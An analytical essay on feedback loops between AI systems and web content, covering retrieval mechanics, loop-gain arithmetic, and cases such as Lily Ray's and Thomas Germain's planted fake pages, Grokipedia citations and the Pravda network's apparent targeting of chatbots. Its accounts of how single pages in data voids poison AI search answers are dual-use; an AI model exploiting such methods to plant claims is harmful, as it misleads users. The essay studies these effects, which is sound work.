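# Feedback loops between AI systems and the content they draw on, and how to monitor them

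## How one AI system's output becomes another's input

A feedback loop occurs when a system's output changes its later input, and so its later output. Most of the AI systems discussed here run on large language models, programs that learn to generate text by training on very large collections of it, much of it from the internet. Chatbots, search assistants and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision) now also write a good deal of the text on the internet. Text therefore passes from one system to another, and some may return to the system that wrote it. How much returns, and how strongly it affects the system, matters because a loop can amplify an error or narrow the range of answers even when each step looks harmless.

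Suppose someone asks the assistant on their phone which dishwasher runs quietest. The assistant queries a search service, and the results include a buying guide that a chatbot wrote for a retailer. The assistant recommends the guide's top pick. The person pastes that answer into a home-improvement forum, and a few days later a search engine adds the post to its index.

So far the influence is one-way. The chatbot's output has changed the assistant's, but nothing yet shows a path back. The loop closes only if the forum post changes something upstream. The retailer's chatbot might draw on the post when it rewrites the guide, or the assistant might retrieve it the next time somebody asks about dishwashers. Either could happen, but evidence that the assistant used the guide doesn't show that either has.

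A chain like this can mislead even if it doesn't form a loop. Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* describes a hypothetical case in which a website publishes a hands-on review of a gadget. A machine summarizes the review, a buying guide draws on the summary, and the guide is then rewritten. When an AI system retrieves these pages together, several websites seem to agree, although only one tested the gadget.

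### Four routes and their speeds

The slowest route is through training data. A page that appears today can change a model's behaviour only after a developer has collected it, trained a model on it and released that model, which typically takes months. The influence is then hard to trace because, as *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) points out, a model that answers without searching cannot attribute its answer to a particular training document. Repeated training on earlier models' output can also cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

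Content reaches an AI system much faster when the system retrieves it at the time of asking, because no model has to be retrained. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published pages about an invented concept and monitored ten AI-search platforms. Eight cited the pages within seven days, with delays ranging from 24 hours to more than five days. In a separate test, the researchers paid a marketing vendor 14 dollars to spread a fabricated research topic, and one platform cited a resulting page within the hour.

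Those delays are for topics that no other web pages covered. On ordinary questions, a new page competes with older ones, and *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models* (2026) reports a median age for cited pages of 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. So retrieval can bring a page into an answer within hours, but most of the pages it brings in are much older.

The same page can be used for both search and training. OpenAI's documentation for website owners lists one crawler (a program that fetches web pages) for search and another for training. Owners can block either one, but if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. The same forum post could then affect ChatGPT's search answers this week and a new model's training next year. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a similar pattern in scholarly publishing, where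 papers, reviews and corrections can enter searchable collections, training pipelines and the systems that evaluate later papers.

Agents can also message each other directly. One agent's reply enters the next agent's input within seconds, with no index or training run in between, and a long exchange can finish before a person looks at it.

People are also a route, and the one whose speed is least predictable. Someone may republish an answer within a minute, or act on it and write about the result a year later. The answer may also change what they ask next. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) suggests that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so an operator who treats each prompt as an independent expression of what the user wants will miss part of the system's own influence. The paper also cautions that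 other experiences can weaken the process as well as strengthen it, and that a change that follows the use of an assistant need not come from the assistant.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Search assistants rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering a question from documents fetched at the time of asking. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, reconstructed the process in ChatGPT from the stream of data that its servers send to the browser. They distinguish three steps:

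1. The system rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries. In the quick-answer settings of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, none of the queries they could observe matched the user's own wording.
2. A search component retrieves candidate pages, about 23 per answer for GPT-5.5.
3. The language model composes an answer from the retrieved text and cites some of the pages, between six and seven on average for GPT-5.5.

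The steps can interleave. In most runs, a slower "Thinking" setting of GPT-5.4 searched again after getting its first results. It issued nearly twelve queries per answer and collected more than 70 candidate sources to cite about eight. Liu and colleagues add a component between search and answer that scores candidates for relevance and credibility.

Retrieval does not change the model. The retrieved passages go into its context window, the text the model processes before it answers, and different passages can produce a different answer. A loop can therefore run through retrieval without any retraining. Such a loop depends on passages reaching the context window, so it can fail at several points. A machine-written page in the index has no effect if the rewritten query misses it or the ranking drops it.

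Chance also plays a large part in which pages turn up. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 the same question twenty times, 44.5% of the candidate addresses turned up in only one run. A page's absence from a single run is therefore weak evidence about whether it influences the assistant.

Druck and Smith simulated a complete loop of this kind. A model answered a question from web pages, expanded its answer into an article, and then answered again with the article in place of one of the original pages. They call such an article a self-authored reference, meaning a retrieved document that the answering model wrote from one of its earlier answers. Asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different answers in ten attempts. After five rounds of replacement, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. The experimenters closed this loop themselves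 by guaranteeing, in this version of the simulation, that the model would receive its own article.

### Direct and hidden loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described what Google's engineers had learned about maintaining such systems. It distinguished feedback loops that stay inside one system from loops that leave it, a distinction that predates search assistants. In a direct feedback loop, which stays inside one system, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. The usual example is a recommender that learns from clicks, because people can click only on what it displayed. Engineers can reduce the problem by randomising some of what the model displays, and adding random noise can also help them detect a loop.

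In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Improving either one changes what visitors click on, and those clicks change how the other behaves. The systems can also belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment firms whose stock-market models react to each other's trades.

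They also warn about undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. Inside a company, access controls can keep them out, but on the open web nearly every consumer is undeclared. At best, the retailer with the dishwasher guide has server logs showing which crawlers fetched the page, but it has no record of what happened to the answers. Loops of either type are harder to detect when they act gradually, for example when a company updates its model only occasionally.

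*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) gives the standard definitions, in which positive feedback amplifies an initial change and negative feedback dampens it. The terms "reinforcing" and "damping" are less likely to mislead, since positive feedback is often harmful.

### Loop gain in a two-system example

How much a loop amplifies a change depends on its loop gain, the fraction of a change in a system's output that comes back to it after one trip round the loop. A linear toy model makes this concrete. Let *a* and *b* be some measurable feature of two systems' outputs, say how favourably each describes a certain dishwasher:

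a = u + 0.6b

b = v + 0.5a

*u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects each system, such as its training or its instructions. The numbers are invented, and real systems will be more complicated.

Now let *u* rise by 10 and stay there. At first *a* rises by 10. That raises *b* by 5, and the rise in *b* returns 0.6 × 5 = 3 to *a*. The loop gain is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The extra 3 makes the same trip and returns 0.9, which returns 0.27, and so on. The sum settles at

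10 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …) = 10 × 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3

A lasting change in *u* thus moves *a* by 1.43 times its size. System *b* ends up about 7.1 higher, although nobody touched *v*.

At a gain of 0.3 the loop is a modest correction. As the gain nears 1 it takes over:

| Loop gain | Final effect of a lasting change | Trips needed to come within 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 times | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 6 |
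| 0.8 | 5 times | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 43 |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 458 |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. If a trip takes a day, a loop with a gain of 0.9 needs about six weeks to show its full effect. If each trip has to wait a month for retraining, the loop needs more than three and a half years, and a short study would show only a slow drift. Small errors in measuring the gain also matter, because a gain of 0.95 instead of 0.9 doubles the final effect from 10 to 20. At a gain of 1 or more, the effect in the toy model keeps growing. Something the model leaves out would have to stop the growth, as a share of answers has to stop at 100%.

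Changing 0.5 to −0.5 turns this into a damping loop. The gain becomes −0.3, so each trip around the loop cancels part of the change, and *a* ends up 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77 times the size of the push.

Measuring one link cannot establish whether there is a loop or how strong it is. Suppose an experiment establishes that *b* affects *a* with a strength of exactly 0.6. If *a* has no effect on *b*, the gain is zero and there is no loop. If the return link has a strength of 0.5, the gain is 0.3, and if it has a strength of 1.5, the gain is 0.9.

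Measuring one complete loop is also not enough, because a system can be part of several. If *a*'s output also returns to it through people who republish its answers, with a gain of 0.2, the total gain is 0.5 and the final effect is twice the original push. Someone who knew only about the loop through *b* would have predicted 1.43 times.

Timing also affects the measurement. Raising *v* by 1 raises *a* by 0.6 on the first pass, but by 0.86 once the loop has settled. A short experiment and a long one would therefore give different strengths for what looks like the same link, although each would be correct for the effect it measured.

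An experiment can measure one link in a feedback loop well without showing whether the loop closes. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 topics about which the web held little reliable material, then questioned three search assistants. The page's content, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of the responses. This is firm evidence that a page can influence answers, under conditions that favoured the page. It does not establish the loop gain, because the researchers did not track whether the answers changed what anyone published next.

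### Predictions that change their own target

Theorists have studied the same structure as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video site that predicts you will like a video displays it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. The prediction helps make itself true, which corresponds to a reinforcing loop. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it, so the prediction helps make itself false, which corresponds to a damping loop.

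*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats every model prediction about people as performative. That seems too broad, because a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani already distinguished private from public predictions in 1954. That same year, they and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

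Perdomo and others brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. In their framework, deploying a model changes its data, which standard theory assumes come from a fixed source. The developer retrains on the changed data, and the new model changes the data again. Under certain technical conditions, this process settles if the product of two quantities is less than 1: how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, and how strongly retraining responds to a change in the data. This product corresponds to the loop gain in the toy model. After each retraining, the distance to the resting point is at most the previous distance multiplied by this product.

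The resting point is not necessarily a good outcome. The model there is the best one for the data that its own use produced, so those data give no reason to change it, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber. A different model might do better on the different data that it would produce. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. This complicates monitoring, because a deployed system's rising accuracy score could mean that the model has learned about people or that it has steered them. A platform's capacity to steer people is called performative power.

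Rankings can be performative too. *CHASE* (2026) simulates creators who repeatedly rewrite their documents to rank higher in a system built on a language model. The ranker stayed the same throughout, but there was still a feedback loop because each ranking led creators to change the documents that went into the next one. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that the ranker rewarded became a weaker guide to independently judged quality. The pattern varied considerably between subjects, and a simulation cannot show that deployed search engines behave this way.

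## Chatbot errors that spread through web search

When a search assistant repeats a false claim, a reader can sometimes trace the error to its source. Most assistants list the pages they drew on, so the reader can open the links and look for the earliest page that makes the claim. The reader can also identify the source when the claim is so odd that only one page could have supplied it. Such an invented detail serves as a marker, a distinctive phrase or made-up fact that makes later reuse of a text easy to recognise.

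### Two chains from 2023

Google opened its chatbot Bard to testers on 21 March 2023. A commenter on the forum Hacker News joked that Google, which is known for closing its own products, would shut Bard down in a year. When Juan Buis asked Bard how long it would last, it answered that Google had already shut it down on 21 March, and Buis posted the answer on Twitter. Sean Endicott reported the mistake in Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake*. By the morning of 22 March, he had updated the article to add that Tom Warren, an editor at The Verge, had found Microsoft's Bing chatbot reporting that Bard was shut down.

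Nearly every step left a public record. Bard cited the joke, and Bing cited a news article about Bard's answer. The claim spread from the joke to Bing in about a day, through two people who were both pointing out a mistake. *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (The Verge, 2023) reports that someone had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown, though it's unclear whether Bing drew on it. The headline is too strong, because Bing cited a report about Bard but nobody showed Bard taking anything from Bing.

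The article that Bing cited was Endicott's own. In Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news*, he reports that after about a day Bing declined to comment on the question. It later answered correctly that Bard had not shut down, citing the same article as before. A citation can therefore suggest that a page reached the model without showing how the model interpreted it.

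AI answers often cite sources that do not support them. The New York Times commissioned an analysis of AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of Google's search results. According to Search Engine Journal, 56% of the correct answers with Gemini 3 cited sources that did not support them, up from 37% with Gemini 2. Anyone who traces errors through citations alone will sometimes blame the wrong page.

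In the other 2023 case, the information scientist Daniel Griffin posted two false chatbot answers about the computer scientist Claude Shannon on his blog, with a disclaimer that they were untrue. Sims recounts in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* that Bing and Bard then used Griffin's page as a source and credited Shannon with a paper he never wrote. Neither indicated that the information had come from chatbots. On 29 September, Griffin said on Twitter that his test seemed to have "poisoned" Bing.

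The origin of the error is hardly in doubt, because the paper does not exist and the chatbots referred to Griffin's page. Sims dates the blog post only to earlier that year, so the error could have taken days or months to reach Bing. Microsoft corrected it and suggested that such errors are more likely on subjects that people have written little about.

Sims presents the case as a documented feedback loop, but the evidence has the same gap as in the Bard case. Nobody reported that one of the chatbots Griffin had quoted later took the false paper from his page or from Bing and answered differently because of it. The case does show that a correction can spread an error. Griffin's disclaimer and Endicott's headline were both clear to human readers, but the systems repeated the false claims anyway.

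### A Google update that never took place

In September 2025 Lily Ray, a consultant in search-engine optimisation (SEO, getting web pages to rank well), asked the search assistant Perplexity for the latest news in her field. As Ray recounts in *The AI Slop Loop*, it described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that Google had supposedly just released. Core updates are broad revisions of how Google ranks pages. Ray, who follows them for a living, knew that Google had not named one in years and already had a search feature called "Perspectives". Nobody had messaged her about an update either. Perplexity cited two posts on SEO agencies' blogs, both of which Ray judged to be AI-written. Stan Ventures, a marketing company, reproduces her public complaint of 26 September.

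The last link, from the blogs to Perplexity, is well supported, but the earlier ones are much less certain. Ray has what she calls a working theory that an invented detail appears in one AI-written article, automated sites copy it, and other automated sites copy them. PPC Land's *The AI slop loop* credits her with "a precise mechanistic account", which is more than she claims. She does not establish which post came first or whether either agency copied the other. They could have given similar prompts to the same chatbot and each received the same invention, particularly since "Perspectives" was already a Google term.

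In 2026 Ray found that ChatGPT and Google's AI search products still described the update as real. She concludes that a feedback loop is compounding the error and that the invented posts are now part of training data. Her observation shows that the error lasted but not that it compounded, because the original posts were still in the search indexes and could have produced the same answers without a loop.

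To show a return path, someone would have to find an agency whose software took the September update from an AI search answer and published it on a page that then changed a later answer. Search Engine Journal outlines such a loop, in which agencies' automated posts copy one another until AI Overviews cites one of them and the first agency writes a case study about it. The article names no agency that did this. It's quite plausible that some have, but in this case the return path remains a conjecture.

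At least one retelling has added another error. Something Inc. claimed in a post for marketers that Ray invented the September update and planted it herself. She did plant a fake update, but it was a different one, four months later.

### How fast a planted page reaches an answer

In January 2026, Ray published an AI-generated article on her blog about a Google core update that never happened. According to the article, Google had approved the update over leftover pizza. Within 24 hours, AI Overviews reported both the update and the pizza, and linked the pizza to Google's real problems with pizza-related searches in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but noted that the announcement did not match Google's formal communications.

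This is better evidence than the September case because Ray knew who had written the page and when it appeared, no other site made the claim, and the pizza detail made it traceable. AI-written text had changed an AI system's answer within a day. Ray deleted the article when she learned that automated feeds and copying sites were spreading it. Those copies could have fed the claim back into AI systems, but she did not track them.

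Ray wondered whether her blog's strong reputation in her trade had helped. In February, Thomas Germain of the BBC tried the same thing on a personal site with few visitors. He spent twenty minutes writing a page called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", ranked himself first, and made up a South Dakota championship as evidence. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

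Germain's test shows how quickly a chatbot can pick up claims from a web page that has no competition. It does not show one AI system influencing another, because he wrote the page himself. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's record of searches for the topic is a flat line. Google blamed a data void, a topic on which search engines find little reliable material, and said it was working to keep AI Overviews from appearing in such cases.

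His page uses a common format, though. Search Engine Journal cites a study of more than 26,000 addresses that ChatGPT used as sources, in which "best X" lists made up nearly 44% of the cited page types. Some came from companies that had ranked themselves first. Neither Ray's test nor Germain's measures how much competition from other pages would slow the spread of a false list about a topic such as running shoes.

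### ChatGPT and Grokipedia

Readers have to trust Ray's judgment that the agency blogs were machine-written, but Grokipedia's authorship is better documented. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. xAI's Grok model generated or rewrote them, except for some that xAI copied in full from Wikipedia. When another company's chatbot cites an article that Grok wrote, it is drawing on another AI system's output.

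In January 2026 the Guardian found that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, cited Grokipedia nine times across more than a dozen prompts. The citations appeared in answers on subjects including the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell and the British historian Richard Evans, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics* reports that the model did not cite Grokipedia on widely covered controversies such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

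The nine citations show that ChatGPT drew on Grokipedia within about three months of its launch. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because they came from a small set of prompts that journalists chose. Exposure may also have changed since then, because Search Engine Journal reports that Grokipedia had lost most of its visibility in Google's results by mid-February.

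A feedback loop is easier to imagine here than in the other cases. Musk has described Grokipedia's method as researching "the rest of the internet" and correcting Wikipedia's articles accordingly. If people publish ChatGPT's answers and Grok uses those pages to revise an entry, a claim could travel from Grokipedia to ChatGPT and back. Grok could also create a shorter loop by answering questions from articles it wrote itself, much as in Druck and Smith's simulation. The Guardian tested only the step from Grokipedia to ChatGPT, so its results show influence in only that direction.

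### The Pravda audits

The largest dispute about how web pages influence chatbots concerns text that comes mainly from people. Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to visit the sites. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network was aimed at chatbots and called the tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

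Two audits in the spring of 2025 tested whether it worked. In March, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published Sadeghi and Blachez's (2025) audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. In April, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a second audit for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review.

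| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| False claims tested | 15 stories that Pravda sites had spread | 13 questions, 5 of them from NewsGuard |
| Answers | about 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |

The figure of 450 answers is an inference from NewsGuard's percentages. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives the full split as 33.55% repetitions, 18.22% non-responses and 48.22% debunkings, which fits 450 answers, or three prompts per story for each chatbot.

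Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard released neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers. They also say NewsGuard chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. NewsGuard does count debunkings separately, so whether the last complaint holds depends on how it classified answers that fell between repeating a claim and debunking it, which outsiders can't check without the classification rules.

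Their own study varied the type of question, so readers can see how much that choice matters. Each question went to four instances of each chatbot from both Manchester and Bern, giving 32 answers per question.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
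| Detailed claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Even these averages don't show how concentrated the citations were. All 34 came from five of the 52 combinations of question and chatbot. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions, and in half of its eight answers to a fourth. Grok-2 cited it in six of its eight answers to a question about fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump. An audit that put only the first three questions to Copilot would have measured a rate of 100%, while one that asked all four chatbots only about widely covered claims would have measured zero.

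The concentration also makes the study's overall figures less reliable. For three of the four chatbots, repeated answers differed in only 3–4% of cases. The 416 answers therefore provide much less information than answers to 416 separate questions would, and swapping two or three questions could have changed the 8% overall citation rate substantially.

Topic alone does not explain the gap between the audits. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Even if all 21 had been answers to NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those questions would have been 13%, far below NewsGuard's 33%. The rest of the gap must come from some mixture of wording, the other stories, the other six chatbots, model versions and how answers were classified. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions and requested sources, which may have led to more careful answers.

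Counting repetitions doesn't show whether a chatbot got a false claim from Pravda. Gemini produced about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims (14 of 21, from the published percentages), and it never cited a Pravda site. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or guessed wrong. Since Pravda copies its material, the claims usually exist elsewhere. NewsGuard's 33% is the rate at which chatbots repeated stories that Pravda carried, and an unknown share of those repetitions would have occurred without Pravda. In the second study, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

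Citations can do some harm even when the answer rejects the claim. Of the 30 other answers that cited Pravda, ten presented it as one source among conflicting reports, and only one identified the site as a known source of disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all types of question, and that a network exploiting voids on purpose would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. The first argument seems too strong, because retrieved pages compete with one another, so even a successful flood of articles would show up first where reliable coverage is thin. A void also does little to explain why someone published a page, even if it explains why a chatbot cited it. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*,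 an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, treats the two explanations as compatible, since hostile states may be targeting the voids.

Voids can also fill up. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) informally tested ChatGPT and Copilot on two claims from NewsGuard's report. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. By then the report had drawn months of coverage, which may have supplied some of the missing material. Publishing an audit's prompts can therefore change the results of the next audit, which makes trends harder to measure.

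Neither audit can measure the share of ordinary conversations that Pravda affects, because that depends on how often people ask the questions that lead to it, and only the AI companies have those records. Neither audit looked for feedback from chatbots to Pravda, for instance whether its operators changed what they published after seeing which claims chatbots repeated.

### When several sites repeat one claim

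Pravda's structure makes it look as though many outlets agree. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* quotes a description of Pravda's sites as "seemingly independent". When five of them carry the same story, they amount to one source, much like the gadget pages in Kumari's example, and their apparent agreement is called false corroboration.

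Even without a propaganda network, several search results can come from a single source. When Bing finally answered correctly about Bard, its first link led to Endicott's article on Microsoft's MSN portal and its fifth to his article on Windows Central, so the same reporter wrote two of its sources. An assistant that retrieves a Grokipedia article copied from Wikipedia, along with the original, also has only one source. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* found AI search tools citing syndicated and copied versions of news articles.

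Additional reports of an event are stronger evidence if each source checked for itself. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Google released an update this week, and that a trade blog is four times as likely to report one if it happened as if it didn't. (The numbers are invented.) One report raises the chance to 50%. A second blog that checked for itself raises it to 80%, and a third such blog raises it to 94%. If the later blogs just copy the first, the chance stays at 50%, no matter how many there are.

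Most real cases fall in between, because some people check before they republish. If the second blog passes on every true report but catches half of the false ones, its repetition raises the chance that the report is true from 50% to 67%. How much a repetition counts as evidence therefore depends on how likely the repeater was to notice an error. The agency posts that Perplexity cited show no sign of such a check.

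Copies may influence an AI system even when they add no evidence. More copies give a rewritten query more chances to retrieve one, and retrieving several leaves less room for pages that disagree. Lawfare describes AI systems reinforcing falsehoods after fringe sites have repeated them widely enough to fill a data void. Ray goes further and argues that these systems treat repetition as consensus, but her cases don't test that. Her own fake update and Germain's hot-dog ranking each reached AI Overviews from a single page, and nobody in these cases compared the effect of one copy with that of several. Repetition was clearly unnecessary where nothing contradicted the page. Controlled experiments are needed to measure its effect where something does.

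Copied errors can help trace where content came from. Two sites can report a real event in the same terms because it happened, but an invented name on both suggests a common origin. If the pages are machine-written, that origin may be a shared source page or a shared model that generated the same name twice. Publication dates can rule out copying in one direction, and matching sentences make copying more likely. Server logs or the agencies' own records of what their software retrieved would be the best evidence of where the error came from.

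## Search assistants that retrieve AI-written pages

Ray's pizza update and Germain's hot-dog ranking reached AI answers because no other pages competed with them. On most subjects, a machine-written page has many competitors. It must rank high enough for the assistant to retrieve it, and the model must then use it instead of the other retrieved pages. An advantage at either step would raise the gain of a feedback loop that runs through search.

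### Machine-written pages in search results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for NAVER, the company behind a large South Korean search engine, measured how search results change as machine-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a public dataset for testing search, and collected ten web pages for each question through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, write 20 more pages per question. For each page, they instructed the model to act as an SEO specialist and merge a random selection of the original pages into one article, working in distinctive keywords from the originals. They added these articles to the pool one at a time, until two-thirds of the pages were machine-written.

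They compared GPT-5-nano as a ranker with BM25, a long-established formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. With each ranker, GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from the top ten pages, and a larger model judged whether the answer was correct.

| Ranker | Machine-written share of the pool | Share of the top ten | Share of cited pages | Correct answers |
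|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 33% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

The machine-written share grew at both steps. In the last round, each question had 20 machine-written pages and ten originals. On average, about eight machine-written pages and two originals made the top ten, so a machine-written page was roughly twice as likely as an original to get in.

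The rankers may have favoured the articles for reasons other than machine authorship. The articles contained keywords chosen to help them rank. Each also combined several sources, and the judge found the right answer in 67% of the articles, compared with 52% of the originals, so even a perfect ranker would have promoted many of them. The experiment realistically tests what a content farm with a cheap model can achieve, but it can't isolate the effect of who wrote the page.

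Answer accuracy moved by less than three percentage points, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed machine-written pages growing to four-fifths of the evidence. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". They also describe it as a collapse in the diversity of sources, which goes a little beyond their data. Articles that merge the same ten originals are probably more alike, but the researchers recorded only who wrote the pages, not how much the pages or the answers differed from one another.

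A second set of pages was adversarial. GPT-5-nano wrote each one as a clickbait article without seeing the originals, then replaced facts in it with plausible false ones. With BM25 as the ranker, these pages took 14% of the top ten results when they made up a third of the pool, 24% when they made up half, and 19% when they made up two-thirds. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, their share stayed below 0.1%. The answering model cited almost none of them with either ranker, though accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

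There were ten originals for ten places, so GPT-5-nano's near-zero share of adversarial pages means that it ranked practically every original above every adversarial page. But nearly half of the originals also failed the judge's test, so it can't have been ranking by truth alone. The adversarial pages may have stood out in other ways, perhaps because their author had never seen the pages that Google considered relevant. A copy of a top result with one fact changed would be harder to filter out.

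Yu and colleagues use "retrieval collapse" for a two-stage process in which ordinary machine-written pages first crowd out other pages, and then false ones get in. They tested the stages in separate experiments, so it is still unknown whether the first leads to the second. No page in either experiment came from the assistant's answers, so the experiments measured influence in only one direction, at the two steps a feedback loop would have to pass through.

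### Source bias

Some ranking systems seem to favour machine-written text over human-written text that says the same thing. Sunhao Dai and others reported this in 2024 and named it source bias. They studied neural retrievers, which convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank passages by how well their embeddings match the query's. To isolate the effect of authorship, they paired each human-written passage with a version that the language model Llama 2 had rewritten without changing the meaning, and put both in the same collection.

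Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test with four retrievers. On a dataset of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE ranked the machine-written version of a correct passage first for 24.7% of queries and the human-written version first for 15.3%. All four retrievers favored the machine-written versions on this dataset and on a second one.

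All four had also been trained on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people marked the passages relevant to each query. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested retrievers that had not yet been trained on such labels, and found no consistent bias. One of them, Contriever, ranked the human-written version first for 27.7% of queries and the machine-written version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, those figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. So the bias appears to come from how developers train a retriever, and the 2024 result doesn't hold for neural retrievers in general.

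Two months later, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reported similar results from a larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They ran 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and compared the shares of human-written and machine-written passages in the top five results, giving higher-ranked passages more weight. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the machine-written versions in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 61. Most of the differences were small, with a split of 55 to 45 or closer in 46 of the 70 combinations, and the largest was 67 to 33. Results for general-purpose retrievers were mixed, and one favoured human-written text on 12 of the 14 datasets.

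Huang and colleagues then trained three label-free retrievers on MS MARCO, after which the machine-written versions were ahead in 38 of 42 tests. The effect of training was less uniform than they suggest, because in eight of those tests the machine-written versions had a larger lead before it. The preference remained with longer machine-written passages, so a bias toward short texts does not explain it.

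Retrievers trained on relevance labels from people can still favour machine-written text, a tendency called source bias. An earlier explanation was that retrievers might treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and machine-written text has low perplexity. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders, and found that it agreed with relevance only about as often as expected by chance. Huang and colleagues offer a broader explanation. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and to use more specific words than the rest of the collection. A retriever can learn to use those traits as a shortcut for relevance, and machine-written text also has them. On this account, a retriever could acquire source bias without being trained on any machine-written passages.

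I find the broader account plausible, but perplexity can only be a small part of it.

Across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between a passage's perplexity and its score was between −0.02 and −0.03, so perplexity accounts for at most roughly 0.1% of the variation in scores. Nobody has yet identified what else the shortcut consists of.

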